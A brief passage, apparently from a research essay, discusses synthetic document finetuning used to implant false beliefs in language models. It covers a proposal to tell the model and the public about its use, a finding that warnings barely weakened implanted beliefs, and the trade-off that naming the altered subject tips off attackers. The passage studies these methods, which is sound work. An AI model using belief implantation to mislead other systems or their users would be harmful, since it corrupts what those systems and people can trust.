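If developers do use SDF on a widely deployed model, Wang and colleagues recommend telling the model so, without necessarily revealing the false claims, and announcing the decision publicly. Telling the model might not make SDF much less effective, since the warning that Slocum and colleagues gave their models barely weakened most of the implanted beliefs. But a model told only that some of its beliefs are false has reason to doubt many true ones. Naming the affected subject would limit that doubt, but it would also show attackers which answers to check.
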